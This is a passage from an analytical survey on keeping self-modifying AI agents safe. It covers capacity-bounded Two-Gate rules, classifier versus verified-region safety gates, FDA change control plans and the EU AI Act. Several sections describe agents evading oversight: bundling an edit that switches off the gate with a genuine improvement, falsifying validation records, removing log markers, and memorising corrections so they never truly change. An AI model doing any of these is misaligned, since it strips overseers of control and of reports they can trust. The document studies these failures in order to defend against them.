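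Building a successor gives people more time, but it is a much bigger change. An engineer can read the edit that removed the markers and see what it does, but a new model can differ from the old one in every weight. If the new model behaves badly, people may find it very hard to trace the behaviour to a particular piece of Claude's work. The old model might also influence the new one's goals without anyone noticing, for instance through the training data it helps prepare.

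Much therefore depends on how carefully people check that work. The Next Web and The Decoder both report that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. They cite Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If Claude makes the writing ten times faster, the change takes 2.8 hours, and more than 70% of that is review.

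The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers three futures possible: progress stalls, people keep control of the direction while AI does far more of the work, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic places itself on the second path. As Claude writes code faster, the incentive to let it review the code also grows. The hyperagent experiments used small programs in isolated environments, and even there the agents could not rewrite the process that evaluated them.

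## Sorting changes by what the agent could come to learn

When an agent changes itself, the change can raise its benchmark score while damaging its ability to learn from what happens next, which the score doesn't measure. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) use this ability to distinguish safe from unsafe self-modification in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They divide changes into five kinds and argue that one criterion covers them all.

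Suppose the kitchen robot is learning to predict which cups will crack in the dishwasher. It could change itself in any of these ways:

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it updates on data | It adjusts its estimates half as much after each broken cup |
| Representational | Which rules it can consider | It starts to consider glaze as well as thickness |
| Architectural | How information flows inside it | It connects the microphone to the part that judges cups |
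| Substrate | The machine it runs on | It moves its program to a chip with less memory |
| Metacognitive | How it approves changes | It tries out each edit for a week instead of a day |

The table leaves out learning that one particular cup is fragile, because that changes neither how the robot learns nor what it could come to believe. It also leaves out replacing the robot's goal, because in this framework the agent uses a fixed utility function to choose its edits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* sorts changes more simply, by whether they affect the model's parameters or the software around it.

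### Measuring what a learner can learn

A learner picks a rule from a set of candidates, its *hypothesis class*. If the robot measures only the thickness of a cup, its class might contain every rule of the form "a cup will crack if it is thinner than this cut-off". It learns by picking the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on the cups it has tested.

An appendix to the paper uses a polynomial classifier, which has a larger class. In a version with one variable, the robot calculates a polynomial of the thickness and predicts a crack wherever the result is positive. A polynomial of degree 1 crosses zero at most once, so it gives a single cut-off. A polynomial of degree 2 can cross twice, so the robot can predict that only cups of medium thickness crack. Each further degree allows one more crossing. Each larger class contains the smaller ones, so raising the degree never worsens the best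 fit to past cups and usually improves it. If the robot has tested 20 cups of different thicknesses, a polynomial of degree 19 can match all 20 results, even if they are random.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility as the largest number of examples for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The degree-1 class can produce all four patterns for two cups, but for three cups in order of thickness it can't produce "cracks, survives, cracks", which needs two crossings. Its VC dimension is therefore 2, and for degree k it is k + 1.

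A class is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some learning method reliably finds a rule almost as good as the best one in the class. More exactly, for any ε and δ above zero there must be a number of examples after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate is within ε of the best. "Distribution-free" means that the same number of examples is enough whether the cups are heirloom china or plastic beakers. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that number is

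m = (VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

To get within 0.05 of the best rule with 95% probability, the robot needs about 2,400 cups for degree 2 and about 13,600 for degree 30. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of cups can guarantee this.

### The boundary

An agent that modifies itself can move from one hypothesis class to another. It can reach a class if its own decision rule would accept a sequence of edits that leads there. According to Theorem 1 in the paper, distribution-free learnability is preserved if and only if the union of all reachable classes has bounded capacity, measured by VC dimension or something similar.

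To see why a bound is enough, suppose one family of rules with VC dimension K contains every class the agent could reach. A large enough sample then gives an accurate estimate of every rule's error at once, so it doesn't matter how many edits the agent makes or where it stops. The rule in the agent's final class that does best on the sample will have an error close to the lowest in that class.

Now suppose there is no bound on the VC dimension of the classes the agent can reach. Then for any k, the agent can reach a class with a VC dimension of at least k, which in the worst case takes on the order of k/ε examples to learn. With ε at 0.05, a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 would take about 20,000 examples, and one with a VC dimension of 10,000 would take about 200,000. No sample size chosen in advance is enough for every class the agent can reach.

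Limiting each step separately doesn't solve the problem. If no edit may add more than one degree to the polynomial, the robot can still reach a VC dimension of 1,001 in 1,000 edits. Even a cap on the size of each class can fail. Suppose every version of the robot contains only one list of the cups that crack. One list classifies each cup in only one way, so its VC dimension is 0. But if the robot may install any list it likes, it can test 20 cups and then install a list that memorises all 20 results, while its predictions about other cups could be anything. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a single family of limited capacity contains every class the agent accepts. They also want one overall cap instead of a separate limit for each kind of change, because the effects of different changes can combine.

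Their agent accepts an edit if it can prove that the edit will immediately raise its utility. Suppose its utility rewards a good fit to past data and includes a small bonus for capacity. If some edit that adds capacity and fits the data is always available, the agent can always prove that such an edit raises utility, using only arithmetic on data it already has. It therefore keeps adding capacity until no distribution-free guarantee applies. They call this the utility–learning tension, and a proof requirement like the Gödel machine's doesn't prevent it if utility is defined this way.

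The capacity bonus matters a lot to this argument. Without it, a robot with 20 tested cups would stop at degree 19 or lower, because it can't improve on a perfect fit. But new cups could lead it to raise the degree again, and if the degree kept pace with the data, the robot would never have enough cups to rely on its predictions.

The other kinds of change mostly reduce to the same criterion. A new architecture matters because of the rules it makes available. A better update rule can't make a class with infinite VC dimension learnable, and on a class with bounded VC dimension, a new update rule does no harm if it still finds nearly the best fit to the data. For update rules that don't find such a fit, Wang and colleagues propose limiting the sum of the step sizes in training. If the loss function is bounded and smooth enough, the expected gap between true error and training error is at most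 a constant times that sum divided by the number of examples. With a sum of 2.5 and 500 examples, the expected gap is at most 0.005 times the constant.

Moving to another general-purpose computer may change the robot's speed but not the number of examples it needs. But moving to a machine with a small fixed memory can make a task unlearnable without changing the VC dimension. For example, rules of the form "numbers above this cut-off count as large" have a VC dimension of 1 for whole numbers. A chip with eight bits of lasting memory has only 256 states, so it can store at most 256 cut-offs, and the right one may not be among them. Bounded capacity is therefore the exact boundary only if the machine can store what it learns.

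### The Two-Gate rule

To keep an agent on the safe side, Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. The engineers set aside n validation examples that the agent doesn't train on, and choose a cap K, a margin τ and an acceptable probability of failure δ. The agent may make an edit only if

- its error on the validation examples falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε = √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)
- its new class lies inside a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K

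The formula for ε also contains a constant, which the examples below take to be 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the family has a validation error within ε of its true error. Validation may then make the old rule look worse than it is by up to ε and the new rule look better by up to ε. The 2ε covers both discrepancies, so each accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ.

With 10,000 validation examples and a failure probability of 5%, the requirement rises quickly with the cap:

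| Cap K | ε | Required improvement, before adding τ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

With a cap of 1,000, a robot that misclassifies 30% of cups can never pass, because even a perfect new classifier would reduce its error by only 0.30. To allow that cap and still require an improvement of only 0.07, the engineers would need about 770,000 validation examples.

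Even the lowest cap in the table is strict. With a margin of 0.01, the robot would have to cut its error from 30% to below 22%. The gate would reject an edit that cut it to 25%, although results on 10,000 cups would leave little doubt that one such edit, chosen in advance, had helped. In return, the engineers can use the same 10,000 examples for any number of proposed edits, and the total probability of failure stays at 5%. They must fix the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation results. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not have this protection against lucky scores.

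The margin also limits how many edits the agent can make. If the robot's error is 0.3 above that of the best rule in the family, and each edit lowers that error by at least 0.01, the robot can make at most 30 edits. With these settings the actual limit is four, because the measured error has to fall by about 0.08 with each edit and can fall by only about 0.37 in total (the 0.3 plus an error of ε at each end). More validation data would bring the limit closer to 30, and Wang and colleagues would let the cap rise as the agent collects more data.

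They also state that the agent's final rule will be nearly as good as the best one in the capped family. This seems to need a further assumption, because their proof compares the final rule only with others in the agent's final class. If nobody proposes the edit that leads to the best rule, or if the gate rejects it, the agent's final rule can be much worse than the best one.

In the first version of the paper, posted in October 2025, Wang and colleagues announced experiments comparing the Two-Gate rule with policies that let capacity grow. The revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, gives no experimental results, although an appendix still lists the settings. One experiment was to raise the degree of a polynomial classifier to as much as 30, with 60 validation examples, a cap of 31 and a "VC constant" of 0.10. If that is the constant in the formula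 for ε, the required improvement was about 0.15 before the margin. With a constant of 1, it would have been about 1.5, and no edit could have passed, since an error rate can't fall by more than 1. Engineers would also have trouble choosing the constant, because one small enough to let useful edits through may be too small for the guarantee to hold.

### Is a learnable agent a safe one?

The boundary protects an agent's ability to learn, whatever the agent uses that ability for. A program that predicts which customers will fall for a fraud can pass both gates each time its predictions improve. The cleaning robot can delete its routine of stopping for toddlers without crossing the boundary, because the deletion doesn't enlarge its hypothesis class.

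Some harmless changes do cross it. Suppose the robot switches to predicting that a new cup will behave like the most similar cup it has tested. Given enough stored cups, this method can produce any pattern of answers, so its VC dimension is infinite. Yet Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, under mild conditions and with enough examples, its error rate is at most twice the lowest possible. The robot can therefore lose a guarantee that covers every conceivable source of cups without failing on the cups in this kitchen.

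Large neural networks raise the same difficulty on a bigger scale. For a common type of network, Wang and colleagues suggest estimating capacity as a constant times W log W, where W is the number of weights. If the constant is 1, the estimate for a network with a million weights is about 14 million. With a cap that high, the gate would need about 55 million validation examples before it could accept even a perfect improvement. In practice, networks of that size learn to recognize handwritten digits from 60,000 examples.

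The paper's answer is that one oversized network may do well on new data, but an agent that repeatedly expands itself accumulates a risk that this tendency can't reliably offset. That may be true, but the paper offers no measurements to support it. Applied literally, the cap would rule out nearly every network now in use, including the first version of the agent.

The guarantees also assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source. An agent that acts on its predictions easily breaks this assumption. If the robot hand-washes every cup it considers fragile, it never finds out whether those cups would have survived the dishwasher. Its new data then come mostly from cups it already considered sturdy, and a low error on those is weak evidence that it predicts well for the rest.

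### Staying open to correction

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues built on this result in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They call an agent *teachable* if, after any sequence of permitted edits, it can still take in corrections and apply them to new cases. Teachability is closer to what people usually mean by safety, because it concerns whether people can still change what the agent does.

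An agent can lose this ability by increasing its capacity. Suppose people give the cleaning robot 200 corrections about toddlers. If the robot's capacity is in the thousands, it can store each correction as a separate exception and leave its general behaviour as it was. It then passes any test based on those 200 cases.

An agent can also lose the ability by shrinking, which the earlier paper's capacity cap doesn't prevent. The robot might prune the part of its network that distinguishes toddlers from laundry baskets because that part doesn't help it clean. This reduces its capacity and may improve its cleaning. But it can no longer represent the difference, so when someone later tells it to stop for toddlers, the correction looks like noise to it.

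Wang and colleagues therefore add a *learnability floor* to the Two-Gate rule, which would also reject edits that leave the agent too unresponsive to correction. Engineers could measure responsiveness by giving the agent a fixed batch of corrections and checking how much its behaviour changes, including on cases outside the batch. They could also reserve part of the network for corrections, so that the agent can't use it up pursuing its ordinary goal.

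The later paper also changes the list of five kinds, although it presents the list as the earlier one. It keeps representation, update rules and the approval of changes, but replaces architecture and substrate with memory and reward. The classification now covers goals, which makes it more useful for judging safety, but the theorem about capacity still does not establish which goals are acceptable.

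A small synthetic experiment compared a classifier that stopped training at a fixed limit with one that continued. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, while the gap between test loss and training loss grew from 0.030 to 0.058. After the same batch of corrections, the first improved by 0.0050 on unseen correction data and the second by 0.0044. The reported spread around each gain was more than 0.003, so the difference is weak evidence. Neither classifier chose to modify itself, since the second only trained for longer. The paper calls the experiment a toy illustration and doesn't claim it applies to large systems.

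### Who guards the gate

The agent may be able to edit the Two-Gate rule itself, which determines which changes are approved. Suppose the kitchen robot proposes to switch both gates off. That edit fails on its own because it doesn't change any predictions and so can't lower the validation error. But the robot could bundle it with a better cup classifier. If the classifier lowers the validation error by 0.09 and stays within the cap, the bundle passes and later edits go unchecked.

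Engineers could add a rule that no package may change the gates, but whatever enforces that rule also needs protection if the agent can edit it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the 2026 paper. They say a gate is meaningful only if the agent can't change it, something outside the agent enforces it, or changes to it have to satisfy the same constraint as other changes. They mention external approval, hardware limits and monitors that the agent can't alter, but note that each has limitations and don't settle on one.

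Applying the constraint to the gate itself is easy if the agent only wants to change a number. A gate with a cap of 10 can accept a new cap of 8 and refuse one of 12. If the agent wants to replace the gate's code with a faster version, the old gate has to verify that the new one is at least as strict in every case. If the new gate relies on proofs, that check can run into the Löbian obstacle again.

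An external gate doesn't have to approve its own replacement, but the agent may still be able to tamper with the evidence the gate uses, as the coding agent did when it removed the markers from its log. If the kitchen robot records which validation cups cracked, it can pass the first gate by recording whatever its new classifier predicted.

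## Filtering changes with a classifier or a verified safe region

A gate can also use a classifier, which judges a proposed change by how closely it resembles earlier changes that turned out well or badly, much as a spam filter judges email. This takes little compute because nobody has to run the modified agent first. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) argues that classifiers can't keep a self-modifying system safe for long, and proposes accepting only changes that stay close to a version that engineers have already verified.

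Scrivens makes the argument in two preprints from March 2026, one on the theory and one on the experiments. Scrivens is the sole author of both, and the Zenodo record of the experimental paper lists Scrivens as an independent researcher. Nobody else seems to have reviewed or replicated either preprint. harryfloyd bases a blog post, *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, on the results but takes them from the abstract.

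### Two demands on a gate

Suppose an agent proposes one change after another. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the "true positive rate") the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens asks for two things:

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The first requirement is that the false-acceptance probabilities add up to a finite total, however long the agent runs. The gate will then almost certainly accept only finitely many unsafe changes, possibly none. The second requirement is that the gate never stops accepting safe changes. A gate can meet the first requirement by rejecting everything, or the second by accepting everything.

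A filter with any constant error rate fails the first requirement. The best classifier in Scrivens's most favourable experiment passed 18.5% of unsafe changes. If its errors are independent, its chance of stopping 20 unsafe changes in a row is 0.815²⁰, or 1.7%. A lower constant rate would only delay the first mistake. A filter therefore has to become stricter as the agent keeps modifying itself, and the theorem is about how many safe changes such a filter can accept.

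### Why a stricter filter accepts less and less

Let A be the set of changes that the filter accepts, and let L(x) be how many times likelier the change x is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. One can calculate the true positive rate by averaging L(x) over the unsafe changes, counting zero for every change outside A. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, then gives, for any α above 1,

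TPR ≤ (E[Lᵅ])^(1/α) × δ^(1 − 1/α)

where E is the average over unsafe changes. The first factor doesn't depend on the filter, so call it C, and write β for 1 − 1/α, which is below 1. The bound becomes

TPR ≤ C × δ^β

If δ goes to zero, the true positive rate must too. Suppose risk falls on a power-law schedule, so that δₙ is at most c/nᵖ for some p above 1. Then TPRₙ is at most a constant divided by n^(pβ). If pβ is also above 1, the true positive rates have a finite sum, and the second demand is not met.

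The proof needs safe and unsafe changes to overlap. Any set of changes that contains some of the safe ones must also contain some of the unsafe ones, and L must not be so large so often that C becomes infinite. (More exactly, C has to be finite for some α above p/(p − 1).)

Suppose the filter gives every change a score. The scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves with the same spread, but safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average. The filter must keep δₙ at or below 1/n². With α = 3, the bound is 2.72 × δ^(2/3).

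| Proposal | Unsafe changes it may accept | Hölder bound on safe changes accepted | Best possible filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1% | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| 100th | 0.01% | 0.59% | 0.33% |
| 1,000th | 0.0001% | 0.027% | 0.009% |

Even if every proposal were safe, the best possible filter would accept only about five of them, ever.

The result depends on the power-law condition. If δₙ may instead fall like 1/(n × (ln n)²), the total risk is still finite, and with these bell curves the best filter meets both demands. Scrivens says that power laws cover every practically relevant schedule, and adds a result for runs of limited length that doesn't assume a power law. With N proposals and a total risk of B, the best strategy is to spread the risk evenly, and the most that a filter can accept is N times its true positive rate at δ = B/N. With the same bell curves and a total risk of 1, the maximum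 is about 15 safe changes out of 500, or 87 out of a million.

This second result is probably more useful to engineers, who never see infinitely many proposals. It is also less discouraging when safe changes are easier to recognise. The limit for 500 proposals rises to 95 if the bell curves are two standard deviations apart. A filter that accepts 19% of safe changes and 0.2% of unsafe ones could be well worth using.

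### How real classifiers did

The main experiments used a neural network with 240 parameters to steer a simulated robot past three round obstacles. A version of the network counted as unsafe if the robot's centre entered an obstacle during a fixed set of test runs. Each proposed change added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. About 19% of these changes left a safe network safe.

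Scrivens first tried three purpose-built gates on 500 proposals. A neural network trained once, in advance, accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. A copy that was due for retraining every 50 steps rejected everything after step 42. The third gate added a rule about keeping clear of obstacles. It accepted 9% of unsafe changes and 5% of safe ones, which is worse than accepting changes at random.

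Fifteen more configurations also failed, bringing the total to eighteen. They combined several standard kinds of classifier with different descriptions of the controller: 13 summary figures, all 240 parameters, or both. One was a deep network that classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly. On new changes, its acceptance rates added up to 52 for unsafe changes and 66 for safe ones, so it had mostly memorised the examples.

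The results were similar for controllers of a jointed arm, a swimmer and a two-legged runner in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On the runner, all five classifiers accepted unsafe changes at a higher rate than safe ones. Safe and unsafe changes were only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations apart in these tests. If both groups followed bell curves that close together, even the best filter that passed 1% of unsafe changes would pass only about 1.3% of safe ones. But the runner counted as "safe" if its score beat 70% of randomly generated controllers, so the filters were predicting performance rather than safety in the usual sense.

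Scrivens generated artificial data with larger gaps between the two groups to test whether classifiers fail only when the groups are nearly identical. The last column gives the theoretical limit for a total risk of 1.

| Gap, in standard deviations | Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted | Most safe changes a filter could accept out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.8% | 54.7% | 4.3 |
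| 1.0 | 28.4% | 65.3% | 15.1 |
| 1.5 | 22.0% | 77.8% | 42.0 |
| 2.0 | 18.5% | 86.4% | 95.0 |

Scrivens counts every row as a failure and concludes that the impossibility is structural. But these classifiers ran at their ordinary thresholds, so their error rates stayed constant, and any constant error rate fails the first requirement by definition. The experiments show that standard classifiers are bad at recognising unsafe changes to a small controller, but they hardly test the theorem, which is about filters that become stricter over time.

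### A safe region around a verified controller

Scrivens's alternative starts from one controller that has passed every test run. The margin, m, is the closest that the robot came to any obstacle. The Lipschitz constant, L, is a limit on how far the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. If a new controller lies within a distance

r = m / L

of the verified one, its path shifts by less than L × r = m, so the robot still can't reach an obstacle. The gate measures the distance and accepts anything closer than r. This is a modest kind of proof. It establishes that a change is harmless in the tested situations, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove that a change is beneficial.

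For one 240-parameter controller, the margin was 0.326 and the estimated constant was 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. Scrivens drew 200 random controllers from inside the region, and all were safe. The gate then accepted all 500 proposed changes, none of which were unsafe, and each check took a hundredth of a millisecond.

The agent eventually reaches the edge of the region. Engineers then test the best controller found so far and, if it is safe, draw a new region around it. Scrivens calls this ball chaining. Ten rounds of it improved the obstacle-avoiding controller's score by 10.4%. In the run that Scrivens describes in detail, the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050 because the robot did better by passing closer to the obstacles. The simulated arm also improved, and its margin grew. That margin was bound to grow with the arm's reward, because the arm counted as safe if its average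 reward was above a threshold. Scrivens, however, calls the result remarkable and says that improvement makes the system safer.

### Is the comparison fair?

The changes that the classifiers evaluated had a standard deviation of 0.01 in each parameter. Across 240 parameters, such a change has a length of about 0.155, or 21 times the radius of the safe region. When Scrivens tested the region on changes of this size, it accepted none of them. The run in which it accepted 500 changes used a standard deviation of 0.00033, about thirty times smaller.

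None of the 500 changes was unsafe at that size, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same perfect record. The changes also can't have been successive steps, because two or three random steps of that length would have carried the controller out of the region. Each change must have started from the verified controller, unless the region moved without a new test.

The number of acceptances also doesn't show how little the agent gains from each one. In another experiment, the agent chose changes to improve performance instead of drawing them at random. The gate accepted all 200, and the score rose about 3%, from 0.2287 to 0.2355. By then the controller had used 95% of the radius. Scrivens's comparison counts each of these tiny steps as equal to one of the much larger changes the classifiers had to judge.

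An engineer could also run the full test on every change. Each test took 410 milliseconds for the small controller, so testing 500 changes would take less than four minutes. At the larger step size, two safe reinforcement learning methods with access to the full test accepted no unsafe changes. Their acceptance rates for safe changes totaled 37 and 78, while the region's totaled 0. The region saves a lot of time only if tests are slow and changes are small.

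Its guarantee also depends on L. Scrivens calculates a provable value of L for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but the usable step sizes in the results come from a much lower estimate based on sampled changes. For the largest controller, the estimate gives a radius of 0.0238, nearly 800 times the 0.00003 given by the provable value.

An estimate can be too low. Scrivens added forbidden zones to the arm's workspace and ran the chaining procedure five times. Four runs let through no unsafe controllers, but the other let through 6 in 400 checks. A valid bound would have ruled these out. In the run Scrivens describes in detail, the margin had fallen to 0.001 by the last round, and the reward had stopped improving halfway through.

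The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Scrivens fine-tuned it for 200 steps, training about 1.26 million added parameters. The gate accepted 158 steps on distance alone. Each of the other 42 steps triggered a safety test of 10 hostile prompts, and the model passed every test. Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. This time the gate accepted 151 steps on distance alone, the model failed 20 of the 49 safety tests, and the final model was unsafe.

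Scrivens takes this as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety test, because the share of steps accepted based on distance barely changed. That share seems to be the wrong thing to measure. If the gate had worked as described, the run would have ended with a safe model, so either training continued from versions that had failed the test or the region contained unsafe versions.

The radius may explain it. Scrivens calculated the radius by dividing a margin of 1.0 by the estimated constant, but in the second run a final score of 0.98 counted as unsafe. If both figures are on the same scale, the real margin was at most 0.02 and the radius was at least fifty times too large.

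### Overlap decides the matter

Scrivens concludes that engineers should base gates on verification rather than classification. But the safe region is also a yes-or-no rule applied to the parameters, and the theorem covers every such rule if safe and unsafe changes overlap. The theorem doesn't apply to the region because, at least if L is right, there are no unsafe controllers inside it, and so no overlap.

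Whether safe and unsafe changes overlap depends on the filter's inputs. Two controllers can have the same 13 summary figures although one hits an obstacle and the other doesn't, so a filter that receives only those figures can't tell them apart. But the tests in these experiments always gave the same result for the same controller, so no setting of the 240 parameters is both safe and unsafe, and a filter that receives all of them faces no overlap. The classifiers that received all the parameters still did badly, because 1,000 examples are too few to learn a complicated boundary in 240 dimensions. More data or a better description of each change might help them, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

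Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply if engineers restrict the permitted changes so that safe and unsafe ones no longer overlap. It also doesn't apply if a perfect filter can tell them apart, and it may not apply if the agent can choose only from a finite set of settings. A whitelist can therefore succeed where a filter on unrestricted changes would fail, provided that everything on the list is safe or the gate can recognise the exceptions.

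One experiment comes close to such a list. Scrivens calculated a separate radius for each group of parameters in a 240-parameter controller. The safe radius for changes to only the time constants, which set how quickly the network responds, was 37 times larger than for changes to the whole network. A whitelist could permit changes to the time constants within that radius and send everything else for review. The gate would have to measure distance from the last verified version, not the latest one, or the agent could leave the safe region through a series of permitted steps.

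Somebody still has to establish that the permitted changes are safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can decide in all cases whether a certified safety property will survive a system's next self-modification. The safe region avoids this difficulty by covering only small changes and a fixed list of situations. For the obstacle-avoiding robot, Scrivens chose a list of 100 pairs of starting points and targets, and the guarantee doesn't extend to a new starting point or a fourth obstacle.

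Someone other than the agent has to choose the situations, because the agent could pick ones in which its preferred change looks harmless. That person also has to notice when the situations change. Suppose engineers let the kitchen robot adjust its arm speed up to a limit they tested with only adults in the room. When the family's toddler learns to walk, a speed the list still permits may no longer be safe, even though nobody has edited the robot or the list.

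## Lists of pre-approved changes in medical software and software agents

Makers of medical software already use something like the whitelist suggested in the forum exchange. Many medical devices use machine learning to read scans or monitor patients, and their makers want to retrain them as new data comes in. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since the law changed in December 2022, a manufacturer can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which includes a list of future changes for the FDA to approve along with the device.

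In most of these cases the manufacturer, not the device itself, makes the changes. But the FDA, like an engineer designing a gate for a self-modifying agent, has to decide in advance which later versions to allow.

### What a plan contains

Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (Title 21 of the U.S. Code), a change to a device needs no new application if it is consistent with an approved plan. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes, so a manufacturer can't get a poor device approved by promising to improve it later.

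The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail how to write a plan. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same three recommended parts. The current version also covers when a change still needs a new submission, with a flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

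The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether all devices will get the same ones. In the 2024 text, the FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan might allow retraining on more data of the same kind, use with a new model of scanner, or an extra input such as the patient's age.

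The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The manufacturer must keep the test data separate from the retraining data, and it sets the pass marks in advance. If a change fails its test because of the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Suppose it allows a new version's detection rate to be up to 3 percentage points lower than that of the version it is compared with. If the manufacturer compared each new version only with the previous one, ten updates could lower the detection rate by 30 points. Comparing it with the original as well limits the total loss to 3 points.

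The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them.

A plan can't change a device's intended use, and it generally can't change which patients or conditions the device is for. The FDA thinks it would have trouble judging most such changes in advance. Its guidance illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices:

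| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or advising patients directly |
| Alarm for unstable patients | Fewer false alarms after retraining | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
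| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Working with more X-ray machines | Also detecting collapsed lungs |

As the ventilator example shows, a change on the list still needs a new submission if the manufacturer doesn't follow the agreed test procedure. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too, so a manufacturer generally can't loosen the plan's requirements on its own.

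The FDA will also consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, including devices that keep learning from new data during use. Such a device modifies itself, at least by the machinery test. The FDA says these devices are more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates. It also recommends that manufacturers discuss these devices with its reviewers before they apply.

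### One device's update

The program Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and doctors sometimes need a surgical biopsy to be sure. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change plan.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve, did some of the work, so it isn't an independent evaluation.

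IMVARIA made one change that the plan had specified. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 combines the original model with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath. If the vital capacity is missing, the program uses version 1.

Version 2 had to meet the same targets as version 1. The researchers ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

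| Measure | Target | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease that it flags) | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (share of patients without the disease that it doesn't flag) | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The researchers also had to show that version 2 was less than 10 points worse than version 1 on each measure, after allowing for chance. Version 2 passed both tests comfortably. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 9.1) and its specificity was 1.4 points higher (−0.5 to 3.7).

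The two versions disagreed about only ten patients. The totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two, a difference that could be luck. This is good evidence that the update did no serious harm on these measures, but weak evidence that it helped. The overall error rate fell only from 26% to 24%, so the Two-Gate rule, which requires a clear improvement, would have rejected the update.

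Comparing two versions also can't reveal a weakness they share. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose vital capacity was above 75% of the predicted value. The new version passed because it was no worse than the old one, even though it missed most cases in patients with milder symptoms or none.

Another concern is that data from the same 300 patients had already been used to support the authorisation of version 1. If IMVARIA tests many more versions on this data, one may pass by luck, or developers may learn from the results what works for these patients in particular. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this.

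Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues mention other research in which a version of Fibresolve that uses clinical data predicted the risk of death in patients with various lung diseases. Selling the program for that purpose would almost certainly require a new submission, because the FDA authorised it to help with diagnosis.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers didn't use them from 2023 to 2025 and called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. These counts don't measure how well devices perform after updates, and the Fibresolve study covers only one update to one device.

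### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

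The exception explicitly covers systems that change themselves, so it is clearer on this point than the FDA's case-by-case approach to automatic updates. However, the Act lets providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, in which case nobody outside the company has to approve the list of changes.

There is little experience with the rule because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved their start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

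### Agents that ask for permission

NanoClaw is software for running AI agents in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and programs. According to its documentation, an agent can request two kinds of change to its container: new software packages, or a connection to an MCP server, which is a program that gives the agent additional tools.

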